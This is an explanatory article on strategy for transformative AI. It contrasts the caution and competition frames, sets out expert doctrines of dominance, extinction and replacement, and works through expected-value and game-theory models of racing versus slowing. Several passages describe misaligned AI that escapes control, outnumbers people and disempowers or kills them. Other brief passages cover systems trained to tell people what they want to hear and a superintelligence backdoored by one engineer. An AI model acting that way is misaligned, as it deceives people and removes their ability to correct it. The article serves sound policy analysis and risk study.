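# Caution versus competition: two ways to think about strategy for transformative AI

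## What are the caution and competition frames?

Caution and competition are two ways of thinking about strategy for transformative AI, AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by automating science and technology. In the caution frame, strategy centres on how and when people build such AI, and on avoiding haste, conflict, and systems that their makers cannot control. In the competition frame, strategy centres on who leads in building it. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, named the two frames in a 2021 essay, *How to make the best of the most important century?*, and observed that people who hold them often favour opposite actions.

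The disagreement has since reached heads of government. In September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", using his preferred name for AI (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). The heads of two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had recently called for more regulation and for pacing, which means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capability. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Trump refused and rejected any international scheme of control, though he also said that "we have to be careful". Two months later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by his office.

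### Transformative AI and misaligned AI

The comparison with the industrial revolution rests on an argument about economic growth. In a later overview, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, Karnofsky writes that for most of history, more resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. This feedback loop broke about two centuries ago, when extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI systems that can do research would restore it, because money could buy more copies of them. Karnofsky thinks this could fit hundreds of years of technological progress into a few months. A country a few months ahead in AI might then have technology centuries ahead of everyone else's.

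In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. Part of what he described has begun. On November 29, 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, wrote to Andy Burnham that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary committee, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. The institute left open whether the process will end in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and each advance speeds up the next.

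Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else. Alignment is difficult because developers train these systems by trial and error rather than writing aims into them directly. They reward some outputs and penalise others, and the system's aims depend on which outputs earned the reward. If the trainers are wrong about a question, they will reward the wrong answer, and may teach the system to tell people what they want to hear. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute's letter states that there are "no known methods" for making a model behave as intended every time.

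This is a nuisance in a weak system, but in a powerful one it could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. This could happen if a single system far exceeded human ability and used that ability to hack, manipulate people and invent weapons. Karnofsky argues that the danger does not require such a system, because systems of roughly human ability that work throughout the economy and can copy themselves could come to outnumber people and control more resources.

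### Four ways the transition could go

The case for caution in Karnofsky's 2021 essay starts from a ranking of ways in which the world might pass into a future where something other than present-day humans is the main force. He has in mind AI systems and also "digital people", computer simulations of particular human beings, which would be as easy to copy as any other software. From worst to best, the ranking runs:

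1. Misaligned AI. Systems with objectives of their own spread through space to fulfil them. They push humans aside, along with whatever humans value, or drive them extinct.
2. Adversarial technological maturity. AI systems do what their owners want, but rival countries or coalitions race to multiply and expand faster than one another, or go to war.
3. Negotiation and governance. Countries plan ahead and make deals. Each country or person might, for example, have the right to create a certain number of digital people within a certain region of space.
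4. Reflection. The world coordinates well enough to put off every irreversible step while people work out together what future they want. The idea comes from the "Long Reflection" in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*.

In a footnote, Karnofsky distinguishes the competition frame from the similar-sounding idea of adversarial technological maturity. Adversarial technological maturity is a condition the world could be in once highly advanced technology exists, while the competition frame is a strategy for the years before that. A government could follow the competition frame, develop advanced AI long before anyone else, and then make good decisions that prevent adversarial technological maturity. Failing to compete well could also make that condition more likely.

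The danger comes from speed combined with permanence. When a population can grow by copying, the groups that move fastest and with the least care may soon outnumber the rest, so every group has a reason to hurry. A government of digital people could also last a very long time, because digital people need not age or die, and whoever runs their virtual surroundings could reset the whole society to an earlier state whenever a challenger came to power. This is an extreme case of lock-in, in which a state of the world, such as one regime's rule, becomes permanent or nearly so. Coalitions that suspect each other of planning lock-in have a motive to attack early, with weapons whose effects nobody can foresee. All of this could happen even if every AI system were perfectly loyal to its owner, so solving alignment would not be enough to satisfy someone in the caution frame.

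Karnofsky treats the order as rough. He would consider adversarial technological maturity worse than misaligned AI if it gave power to people who set out to inflict suffering. He also acknowledges that little is known about the upper half of the list. In 2021 there was almost no discussion of how a reflection would work, and he was unsure whether one could reach a fair result. So the ranking supports caution mainly because he thinks its two worst outcomes are much worse than the others and have a real chance of happening.

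### What people in each frame want done

He uses the ranking to work out what people in the caution frame would do. They would build trust between the major powers, perhaps with an AI version of the Pugwash conferences, which brought scientists together to reduce the risk of war. They would also push back against hawkish foreign policy, discourage governments and investors from pouring money into AI research, and press AI companies to think through the consequences of their research before publishing it or scaling it up.

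In the competition frame, the questions are about character, such as whether the leading government is authoritarian, whether it understands the risks, and whether it would use advanced technology to entrench one group's dominance. Karnofsky says he doesn't feel great about any government on that last point. People who are confident of their answers would try to increase AI investment in less authoritarian countries and help speed up companies whose leaders seem likely to make wise decisions.

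These programmes conflict over whether to persuade American policymakers that the United States must develop transformative AI first. Doing so helps in the competition frame, because it makes a democracy more likely to take the key decisions, but does harm in the caution frame. Karnofsky expects American policymakers to lean towards competition anyway, at the expense of care, and fears a nationalised project that is focused only on speed and provokes other governments into starting their own. He adds that the effort could fail even by the competition frame's standards, since some of those governments might mobilise public money faster than the United States.

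By contrast, a campaign against heavy investment in AI appeals more to someone in the caution frame. If it works, researchers have more time to work on alignment and diplomats have more time to build trust. But the investors most likely to listen are in open societies, where such campaigns can operate, and an authoritarian rival doesn't have to slow down with them. Someone in the competition frame would therefore worry that the delay lets the wrong government catch up.

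In the 2021 essay, Karnofsky puts serious weight on both frames. He is unsure which is more helpful, "if either is", though he fears that the competition frame will attract more support than it deserves. He notes that either frame can support actions usually associated with the other. For example, a cautious person might want one country to hurry now so that it gains enough of a lead to take its time later. In his later overview, he reduces the frames to two propositions he feels fairly confident in, that it would be bad for AI systems to defeat humanity and that it would be good for good decision-makers to make the key decisions. He gives priority to preventing AI systems from defeating humanity, partly because nothing else on his list of issues would matter if that failed.

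The proposition about decision-makers is also harder to act on. Karnofsky has watched two companies each explain that it must build transformative AI before the other does. He suggests trusting those who show that they would give up some of their own chance of leading to lower everyone's risk of catastrophe. This test brings caution into the competition frame because it treats a developer's care as the evidence that the developer deserves to win.

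How much weight each frame should get depends on several cruxes, disputed questions whose answers would change which strategy a person favours. These are how hard alignment is and what extra time would achieve, what rivals intend, how much a lead is worth, and whether a leader or a group of rivals can slow down. Karnofsky writes most about the difficulty of alignment, and found practically no consensus on it, even among specialists.

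In his view, some work helps whatever the answers are. Technical research on alignment can lower the risk of the worst outcome and also show how large that risk is. Research on the open strategic questions makes every later choice better informed. Helping country X get ahead might be good or bad, but giving country X more inclusive values and more thoughtful leaders would be good in either case. He also wanted many more people, above all in governments and AI companies, to take these possibilities seriously and ask what would be best for the whole world. He thought such people were scarcer than money, and doubted that even $1 trillion, sent to the right place, would let everyone relax.

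Alignment research can add to the haste that the caution frame warns against, because work that makes AI do what people want also makes AI worth selling. One example of alignment research on his list was training systems on human feedback so that they write better summaries. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) credits the general form of that technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, with making ChatGPT and similar systems possible. ChatGPT did a great deal to set off the commercial race.

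### The same division in predictions about AI

In that paper, Amadori and colleagues mainly sort experts' published statements by what the experts predict, whereas Karnofsky sorted strategies. They arrived at a similar dividing line without using his terms. They have a side in the debate, since two of the four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field. They did not count how many experts hold each view, so the paper describes the arguments but does not measure their popularity. It distinguishes three doctrines.

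| Doctrine | How powerful AI becomes | Do people keep control? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Superintelligence, probably within years | Yes, those who build it first | The first builder can overpower every other state |
| Extinction | The same | No | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Replacement | Able to do some or most human work | Not the central question | Large economic effects, but states and markets survive |

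Adherents of the dominance doctrine believe that once AI systems do AI research, whoever is ahead will improve faster than everyone behind, until a small lead becomes impossible to close. They expect the leader to then apply the same systems to military technology, such as massed drones, defences against nuclear missiles, or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. This would give it a decisive strategic advantage, superiority large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others, and it could shut down every other AI programme by threat or by force. Some adherents hope instead that a coalition of democracies will stay ahead and use its position to bargain for limits on the spread of the technology. Amadori and colleagues object that a small group that controlled a superintelligence, perhaps through a back door that one engineer had installed, could seize power inside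 the winning democracy, because it would no longer need the cooperation of anyone who could restrain it.

Adherents of the extinction doctrine accept most of this account of AI's power and speed, but reject the assumption that the builders will stay in charge. Yet according to Amadori and colleagues, nearly everyone who thinks superintelligence is feasible soon, including many heads of AI companies, agrees that if somebody built one before solving alignment, people could not control it, because it would out-plan them. The two groups disagree about whether a solution will arrive in time. Who builds superintelligence first matters enormously if it does, but hardly matters otherwise, because the builder would lose along with everyone else.

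The dominance doctrine thus supplies the usual premises for the competition frame, and the extinction doctrine supplies those for the caution frame, but the fit is loose. A government that believed in decisive strategic advantage might for that reason seek a treaty rather than gamble on winning. No doctrine corresponds to adversarial technological maturity, in which people keep control of their AI and still ruin the future by fighting over it. Individual people don't fit neatly into one doctrine either. The paper draws on statements by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to describe the dominance doctrine, lists his 10–25% estimate of catastrophe in the section on extinction, and presents one of his essays as an embodiment of the replacement doctrine. A reader of the authors' summary, *Three main views on the future of AI*, commented that the three views also leave out people who hope to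 merge with AI and people who think a superintelligence with non-human values might still be benign enough to live with.

### Views that reject both frames

If the replacement doctrine is right, both frames lose much of their point. Its adherents expect AI to take over a great deal of human work, and some expect mass unemployment or a flood of convincing fakes, but they do not expect AI to end the system of separate states or escape human control. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares AI with electricity. Thomas Edison may have "won" electricity, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country has electricity today. If AI is no more important than electricity, winning it would not change the balance of power either, so people who speak of winning AI must expect it to be something stranger.

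The best-known statement of a view close to this one is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They also direct the argument at caution, saying that drastic measures that assume an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They recommend resilience instead, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position for a time of faster progress in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative, but write that many AI executives and many of the industry's fiercest critics both wrongly assume that capability alone will remake society, when the pace depends on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, a model may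 find a promising drug quickly, but the clinical trials will still take years.

This position is conditional. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. The evidence on recursive self-improvement is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, which expert reviewers firmly rejected. The AI Security Institute, however, sees evidence that AI is already speeding up the development of its successors. Both findings can be true, since AI may greatly help human researchers long before it can work without them. But the institute's finding concerns the condition Narayanan named, so the case for treating AI as a normal technology is weaker than it was in 2025.

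Matthew Barnett, a researcher who went on to found an automation company, starts from the opposite expectation but still rejects both frames. He expects billions of autonomous AI agents and a world that AI systems largely manage and govern, and he considers this more or less unavoidable in the long run. He therefore thinks attempts to constrain or delay AI risk postponing the inevitable for little benefit. He would focus instead on the institutions AI will operate in: predictable law, incentives to engineer systems well, and social structures that can adapt without collapsing.

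Barnett thinks the values of particular AI systems matter less than people in the caution frame suppose. Humans with different values mostly live in peace because law, trade and compromise leave even the strong better off than fighting would, and he expects the same to hold among AIs. He also does not expect AIs to unite against humanity, and thinks a conflict would more probably be between groups that each include both AIs and humans. Alignment remains a problem in this picture, but the effort that goes into it depends on developers' incentives. In his example, AI systems that do not own their own labour would have a motive to rebel. A legal right of self-ownership might remove that motive, with some loss of economic growth.

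Coordination is the weak point in Barnett's argument. Copies of one model may share the same aims and cooperate with each other far more easily than with people, and a legal order is safe only while no bloc could gain by overturning it. Barnett grants that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than humans can. He expects people to hand over control before then, when AIs are only modestly better at it, so that the unified bloc never confronts humans who are still in charge. His argument depends heavily on this forecast about timing. His view also partly supports caution, because institutions improve slowly, and anyone who believes that they decide the outcome has a reason to want transformative AI to come later.

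*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the fullest case that it matters little who builds AI first. Barnett and colleagues argue that technologies arrive in much the same order whatever anyone decides, and they cite simultaneous inventions as evidence. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. If AI is similar, who wins the race mostly affects when it arrives. The essay serves Barnett and colleagues' business of automating all jobs, and it ends by inviting engineers to apply. Luke Drago, a co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, replied in *Technocalvinism* that people can influence which technologies come first. The history of invention also supports a weaker claim than the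 one in the title. Barnett and colleagues accept that barriers can delay a technology, and delay is a large part of what people in the caution frame ask for. They also write that any nation that declines to adopt AI will soon fall far behind the rest, which would give a government that believed it a strong reason to compete.

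## How can the two dangers be weighed in one calculation?

Someone who fears both misaligned AI and a bad winner has to compare the two dangers, because extra care usually takes time and can cause a developer or country to lose its lead, meaning the time by which it is ahead of the next. An expected-value calculation compares them by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The small model below illustrates this, using only invented numbers.

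### Racing or slowing alone

An actor, such as a state or a company, must choose between racing and slowing down. It has one rival, and whichever of them leads will build the AI that settles the future. A future with misaligned AI is worth 0, whoever builds it, and an aligned future in which the actor leads is worth 1. The rest of the calculation depends on six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Base case |
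|---|---|---|
| w_f | Chance that the actor leads if it races ("f" for fast) | 0.9 |
| w_s | Chance that the actor leads if it slows | 0.6 |
| m_f | Chance that its AI is misaligned if it races and leads | 0.2 |
| m_s | Chance that its AI is misaligned if it slows and leads | 0.1 |
| m_r | Chance that the rival's AI is misaligned if the rival leads | 0.25 |
| v | Worth of an aligned future that the rival leads | 0.5 |

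A rival's lead is worth R = (1 − m_r) × v, which in the base case is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Each strategy is then worth

w(1 − m) + (1 − w)R

with the fast or the slow values of w and m. Racing scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.7575. Slowing scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.69. Slowing halves the risk from the actor's own AI, but it also quadruples the chance that the rival leads, and with these numbers that costs more.

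Racing is the better choice when

w_f(1 − m_f) + (1 − w_f)R > w_s(1 − m_s) + (1 − w_s)R.

Collecting the terms in R and dividing by w_f − w_s, which is positive as long as slowing costs some chance of leading, gives the break-even:

R < [w_f(1 − m_f) − w_s(1 − m_s)] / (w_f − w_s).

In the base case, the right-hand side is (0.72 − 0.54) / 0.3 = 0.6. A rival's lead is worth only 0.375, so racing is better by a wide margin, but modest changes to the inputs reverse that result.

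| Change from the base case | Racing | Slowing | Racing wins if R is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7575 | 0.69 | 0.6 |
| A better rival (v = 0.8) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.6 |
| A milder slowdown (w_s = 0.8) | 0.7575 | 0.795 | 0 |
| Riskier haste, more useful time (m_f = 0.5, m_s = 0.2) | 0.4875 | 0.63 | −0.1 |

The actor becomes indifferent only when it thinks the rival's aligned future would be four-fifths as good as its own. The milder slowdown still halves the risk, but lowers the chance of leading by ten points instead of thirty. Racing would then be the better choice only if a rival's lead were worse than extinction. Slowing is better whenever the actor keeps at least a 73% chance of leading. Two people who argue about "slowing down" may therefore agree on every other number but have different slowdowns in mind.

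### The level of risk and what time buys

The last row of the table changes two things at once, since haste becomes more dangerous and delay also removes more of the danger. Rearranging the break-even separates them. Slowing is better when

w_s(m_f − m_s) > (w_f − w_s)[(1 − m_f) − R].

The left side is the benefit of taking more time, which is the reduction in misalignment risk multiplied by the chance that the actor still leads and can make use of that reduction. The right side is the loss from taking more time, which is the drop in the actor's chance of leading multiplied by how much better it is for the actor to lead, even after rushing, than for a rival to lead.

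Suppose alignment is harder for everyone, so that an actor that races and its rival each run a 50% risk. If slowing cuts the actor's own risk only to 40%, racing scores higher, at 0.475 to 0.46. If slowing cuts it to 20%, slowing scores higher, at 0.58 to 0.475. Racing is equally dangerous in both cases, so a high estimate of its risk is not enough to decide between racing and slowing.

The level of risk still matters somewhat, because a delay can't reduce a low risk by much. In the base case, even a delay that eliminated the actor's whole 20% risk would give slowing a value of 0.75, just below the 0.7575 for not slowing. When every actor's risk is 50%, a cut of 12.5 percentage points is enough to make slowing at least as good.

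Slowing alone doesn't help if extra time doesn't reduce the risk. If both sides face the same risk m at any speed, racing beats slowing by (w_f − w_s)(1 − m)(1 − v), which is never negative unless the actor prefers its rival's future to its own. Slowing only passes the same gamble to the other side. At a risk of 95%, racing scores 0.0475 and slowing 0.04, so the sensible response is to look for a third option. Very hard alignment is therefore an argument for both sides to stop together, but a poor argument for one side to hold back while the other continues.

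More complex published models depend on the same quantity. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calls it the "value of a month", meaning the cumulative danger that one more month of delay removes. Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability arrives, but it also exposes the world for longer to dangerous systems that already exist. When Gan sets the rate of safety learning to zero, delay only adds exposure, so even a perfectly coordinated industry would not slow down. In the notation above, m_s would then be higher than m_f. However, every company in Gan's model eventually finishes, so the model does not include the option of stopping permanently.

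The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long a single decision-maker should wait before launching superintelligence. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without it. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. Waiting lowers the chance of failure, but people go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. The best delay is

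t = (1/r) × ln[p(d_0 + r) / (d_0 − d_1)]

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk, and d_0 and d_1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the logarithm comes out at zero or below, the best choice is to launch at once.

If the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the optimal choice under the formula is to launch immediately, because waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. At 10% a year, the optimal wait is about nine years. At 90% a year, it is less than two years, because safety work soon removes most of the risk. Long delays make sense only between these extremes, except when catastrophe is nearly certain and the risk never falls. In that case, the optimal choice in Bostrom's model is never to launch.

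Bostrom also expects extra time to improve safety more at some stages than at others. Once developers have a system capable of the dangerous step, they can test it and use it to speed up safety research, so he expects rapid progress at first and then diminishing returns. For many settings of his model, the best strategy is therefore to move quickly until that point and then pause for months or a few years, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His model doesn't include a rival, so it leaves out the risk of falling behind a rival, which is the competition frame's main concern.

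### The self-defeating precaution objection

Many opponents of restraint argue that precaution defeats itself because the careful actor falls behind and someone less careful builds the AI instead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Bostrom describes ways this could happen. A pause might drive research underground or towards less cooperative states. A pause with an exemption for national security might push research from civilian companies into the military, where there is less openness and perhaps less competence at alignment.

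In the model, this claim means that w_s is far below w_f and that m_r is high. One test is to count only the total risk of misaligned AI from either side, wm + (1 − w)m_r, and ignore whose future is better. In the base case, slowing lowers this total from 20.5% to 16%, even though the rival is the more dangerous developer and becomes four times as likely to lead. Racing still scores higher, but only because the actor values an aligned future under its rival half as much as one under its own lead. That is a reason to care who wins, but it doesn't show that caution backfires.

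Slowing raises the total risk only when the rival's risk is above

(w_f m_f − w_s m_s) / (w_f − w_s).

In the base case this threshold is 0.4, so the rival would have to be twice as dangerous as the actor in haste and four times as dangerous as the actor taking care. With the milder slowdown the threshold rises to 1, and no rival could be dangerous enough. But if the extra time doesn't reduce the danger, so that m_s stays at 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.2, and any rival more dangerous than the actor is enough. The objection therefore holds against a drastic slowdown that achieves little, especially when the rival takes few precautions.

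People in politics often raise this objection against much smaller measures. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Senator Ted Cruz's advice in May 2025 to out-innovate China and "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". It also quotes the head of a technology trade group, who defended a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation as "important in the race against China". The objection to such rules needs evidence that they would erase much of the lead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander instead calls the effect of safety measures "so small that even the sign is uncertain", in part because the United States is far ahead in computing power.

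If he is right, w_s is almost equal to w_f, and a rule needs to achieve very little to be worthwhile. With the other base-case numbers, a rule that lowered the chance of leading by one percentage point would make up for that loss by cutting misalignment risk by half a point. Its defenders would still have to show that such a light rule reduces the risk by even that much.

### Extinction, oppression and the present

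Better evidence about a rival's conduct would narrow the ranges for v and m_r, but part of v is a value judgement. Someone who thinks any aligned future is about as good as any other will set v near 1. At exactly 1, only the total risk of misalignment counts, and in the base case slowing scores 0.84 and racing 0.795. Someone who thinks permanent rule by an authoritarian rival would be as bad as extinction will set v at 0, and someone who thinks it would be worse will need a negative number. At −0.5, racing scores higher than even the milder slowdown, 0.6825 to 0.645.

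The scale also needs a value, s, for the world as it is now, without transformative AI, because nobody can judge a joint stop without one. If both sides could stop, even an actor sure of leading would prefer a joint stop whenever its chance of building aligned AI was below s. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, measures how bad doom is and how good victory is relative to the present. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, s is 0.9, and a 10% risk of doom is enough to remove the incentive to break a mutual pause. If doom is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough.

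Bostrom's assumptions put s at the other end of the scale, at about 0.03, because people would live 40 more years without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one. On these assumptions, launching at once is better than never launching unless the risk of universal death is above 97%. Even the gamble with a 95% risk, which looked hopeless above, would lengthen the average life. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below one in three for launching to be better.

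These limits count only people alive today. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations to later work, and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The answer also varies among people alive today, because the old and the sick gain more from an early launch than the young and healthy. In an earlier paper, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder calculated what risk it would be rational for humanity as a whole to accept, and arrived at a few percent. He found even that surprisingly high, and warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more. The difference between a few percent and 97% comes mostly from whose interests are counted, and no discovery about AI would remove it.

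### Rivals who react

The model holds the rival's behaviour fixed. *Counter-considerations on AI Arms Races* observes that advocates of racing commonly make the same assumption when they claim that China would race whatever the United States did. If the rival responds, slowing could look better or worse than in the table. A rival that also slowed down would raise w_s and lower m_r, while one that sped up to take advantage would do the reverse.

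Economists have found some reason to expect restraint to spread, at least among companies. UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's school of public policy, reports research in which competitors slow down when a firm credibly commits to going slower. Gan finds that this response achieves much less than a common rule would. In Gan's main scenario, three companies each put half of their computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one company cuts that share to almost nothing, the others cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance falls to 57%. A rule holding all three to the same low level would reduce it to 6%. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario, so the comparison between 57% and 6% is more informative than either number alone.

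In a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive a break-even for two countries that choose at the same time. Each accelerates whatever the other does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

where A and B are the payoffs for arriving first and second, x is the chance of arriving first for a country that holds back while the other accelerates, and c is the cost of haste. As in the simple model, a better chance of leading is set against added danger. But here both countries pay c as soon as either of them accelerates. Once the rival has done so, restraint buys no safety at all, which is a harsher assumption than the one behind m_s.

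Slowing down together would change both sides' scores. Suppose the actor keeps its 0.9 chance of leading and each side's misalignment risk is 0.1. The actor then scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.855, well above the 0.7575 for racing. Whether the actor should attempt a joint slowdown depends on what happens if the attempt fails. If failure means the actor has slowed alone, the attempt needs at least a 41% chance of success to be worthwhile. If the actor can return to racing with its lead intact, any chance of success is enough.

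*AI 2040: Plan A* is a detailed proposal for such a slowdown, in which countries would regulate their own companies and check on each other's. Rodriguez and Cox report that its writers give the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and that one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, still sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it does. A 5–20% chance is well below 41%, so attempting the plan would make sense for an actor with the base-case numbers only if that actor kept most of its lead while negotiating.

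## What does game theory say about a race that the winner may lose?

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. It treats a rival as someone who is also deciding whether to race, rather than someone whose behaviour is fixed. It then looks for equilibria, combinations of choices in which neither side would want to change its choice if the other side's stayed the same.

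### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

Take two evenly matched states, A and B, each of which either takes care or races. If both do the same, each has an even chance of leading. If only one races, it leads with probability 0.9. The outcomes have the same values as before: 1 for leading an aligned future, 0.5 for an aligned future that the rival leads, and 0 for misaligned AI. Careful development is always safe in this example, while hurried development produces misaligned AI with probability m. With m at 10%, the payoffs are these, with A's first:

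| | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.51, 0.86 |
| A races | 0.86, 0.51 | 0.68, 0.68 |

A gets more by racing whether B takes care (0.86 against 0.75) or races (0.68 against 0.51). B is in the same position, so both race and end up with 0.68, although both could have had 0.75 by taking care. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but who both serve longer sentences than if they had both kept quiet.

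With m at 50%, the payoffs change:

| | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.33, 0.50 |
| A races | 0.50, 0.33 | 0.38, 0.38 |

A still prefers to race if B races, but now prefers care if B is careful. This is a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares goes hungry. Mutual care and mutual racing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on whether each side trusts the other to be careful. At this level of danger, A should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that B will be too. At m = 30%, that threshold rises to 61%.

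When m exceeds 22%, racing against a careful rival is worth 0.9(1 − m) + 0.05, which is less than the 0.75 from mutual care, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. When m exceeds 67%, care is better even against a rival that races. If the rival's victory were as bad as extinction, these thresholds would rise to 44% and 80%.

Chicken arises when the danger comes mainly from both sides racing at once, perhaps because neither has time for tests or because the contest could end in war. Suppose a lone racer runs a 10% risk of disaster, but two racers run a 50% risk:

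| | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.51, 0.86 |
| A races | 0.86, 0.51 | 0.38, 0.38 |

Now A wants to race if B is careful and to yield if B races. B faces the same choice, so the two are like drivers heading for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In both stable outcomes, one side races and the other yields. Each side therefore has a reason to convince the other that it will never yield, and the worst result comes when both commit to racing.

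### Racing to the precipice

Governments and companies can choose how much care to take, and they have some idea of how far along they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, includes both of these features in a four-part model that much of the later work starts from.

1. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters a great deal compared with cutting corners.
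2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster.
3. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
4. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to all.

At an enmity of 1, a team would as soon see a disaster as a rival's safe victory.

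Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader, with safety level s, is ahead by a gap Δ. The runner-up can overtake by setting its safety level just below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up will therefore overtake whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader must lower its safety to Δ/e to stay ahead. With a gap of 0.1 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 10% and causes a disaster nine times out of ten. Halving the enmity doubles its safety level to 20%.

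Suppose instead that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each of n teams then chooses a safety level of μ/(ne) or 1, whichever is lower. Cutting safety lowers the value of any win, and a team doesn't know whether the cut will change who wins. The table shows the average chance of disaster with two teams.

| Skill (μ) and enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
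|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and his co-authors called it surprising that information increases the danger. A leader who knows the gap is large can take more care, but one who knows it is small cuts safety towards zero, and on average the harm outweighs the benefit. In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own progress nor their rival's. For a team that knows its own progress, also knowing the rival's can raise or lower the danger, depending on the numbers, and in the last row it lowers it.

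*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to competing firms, points out that giving everyone a payoff of 0 after a disaster assumes that the disaster hurts them all equally. The model also doesn't include the option to refuse to build, because some team always wins.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing, which they consider closer to how governments decide. A race ends for each state in a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss, in which the rival wins and keeps control of its AI, is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe both states lose C, which can be larger than anything a state could gain by winning. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys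 of experts, and zero if the winner paused.

The formulas give two thresholds for two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with little uncertainty about what it takes to win. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, racing is best whatever the rival does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt. Above 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races. On a scale where catastrophe is worth 0 and victory 1, a safe loss is worth 0.61 at the first threshold and 0.90 at the second. A state therefore has a reason to join a mutual pause once it thinks a future under its rival would be at least about three-fifths as good as one under its own lead.

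The thresholds depend heavily on the other assumptions. With W at 0.7, they fall to 0.8 and 5.9, because losing safely is less bad. Doubling the uncertainty lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that races can be less confident of winning.

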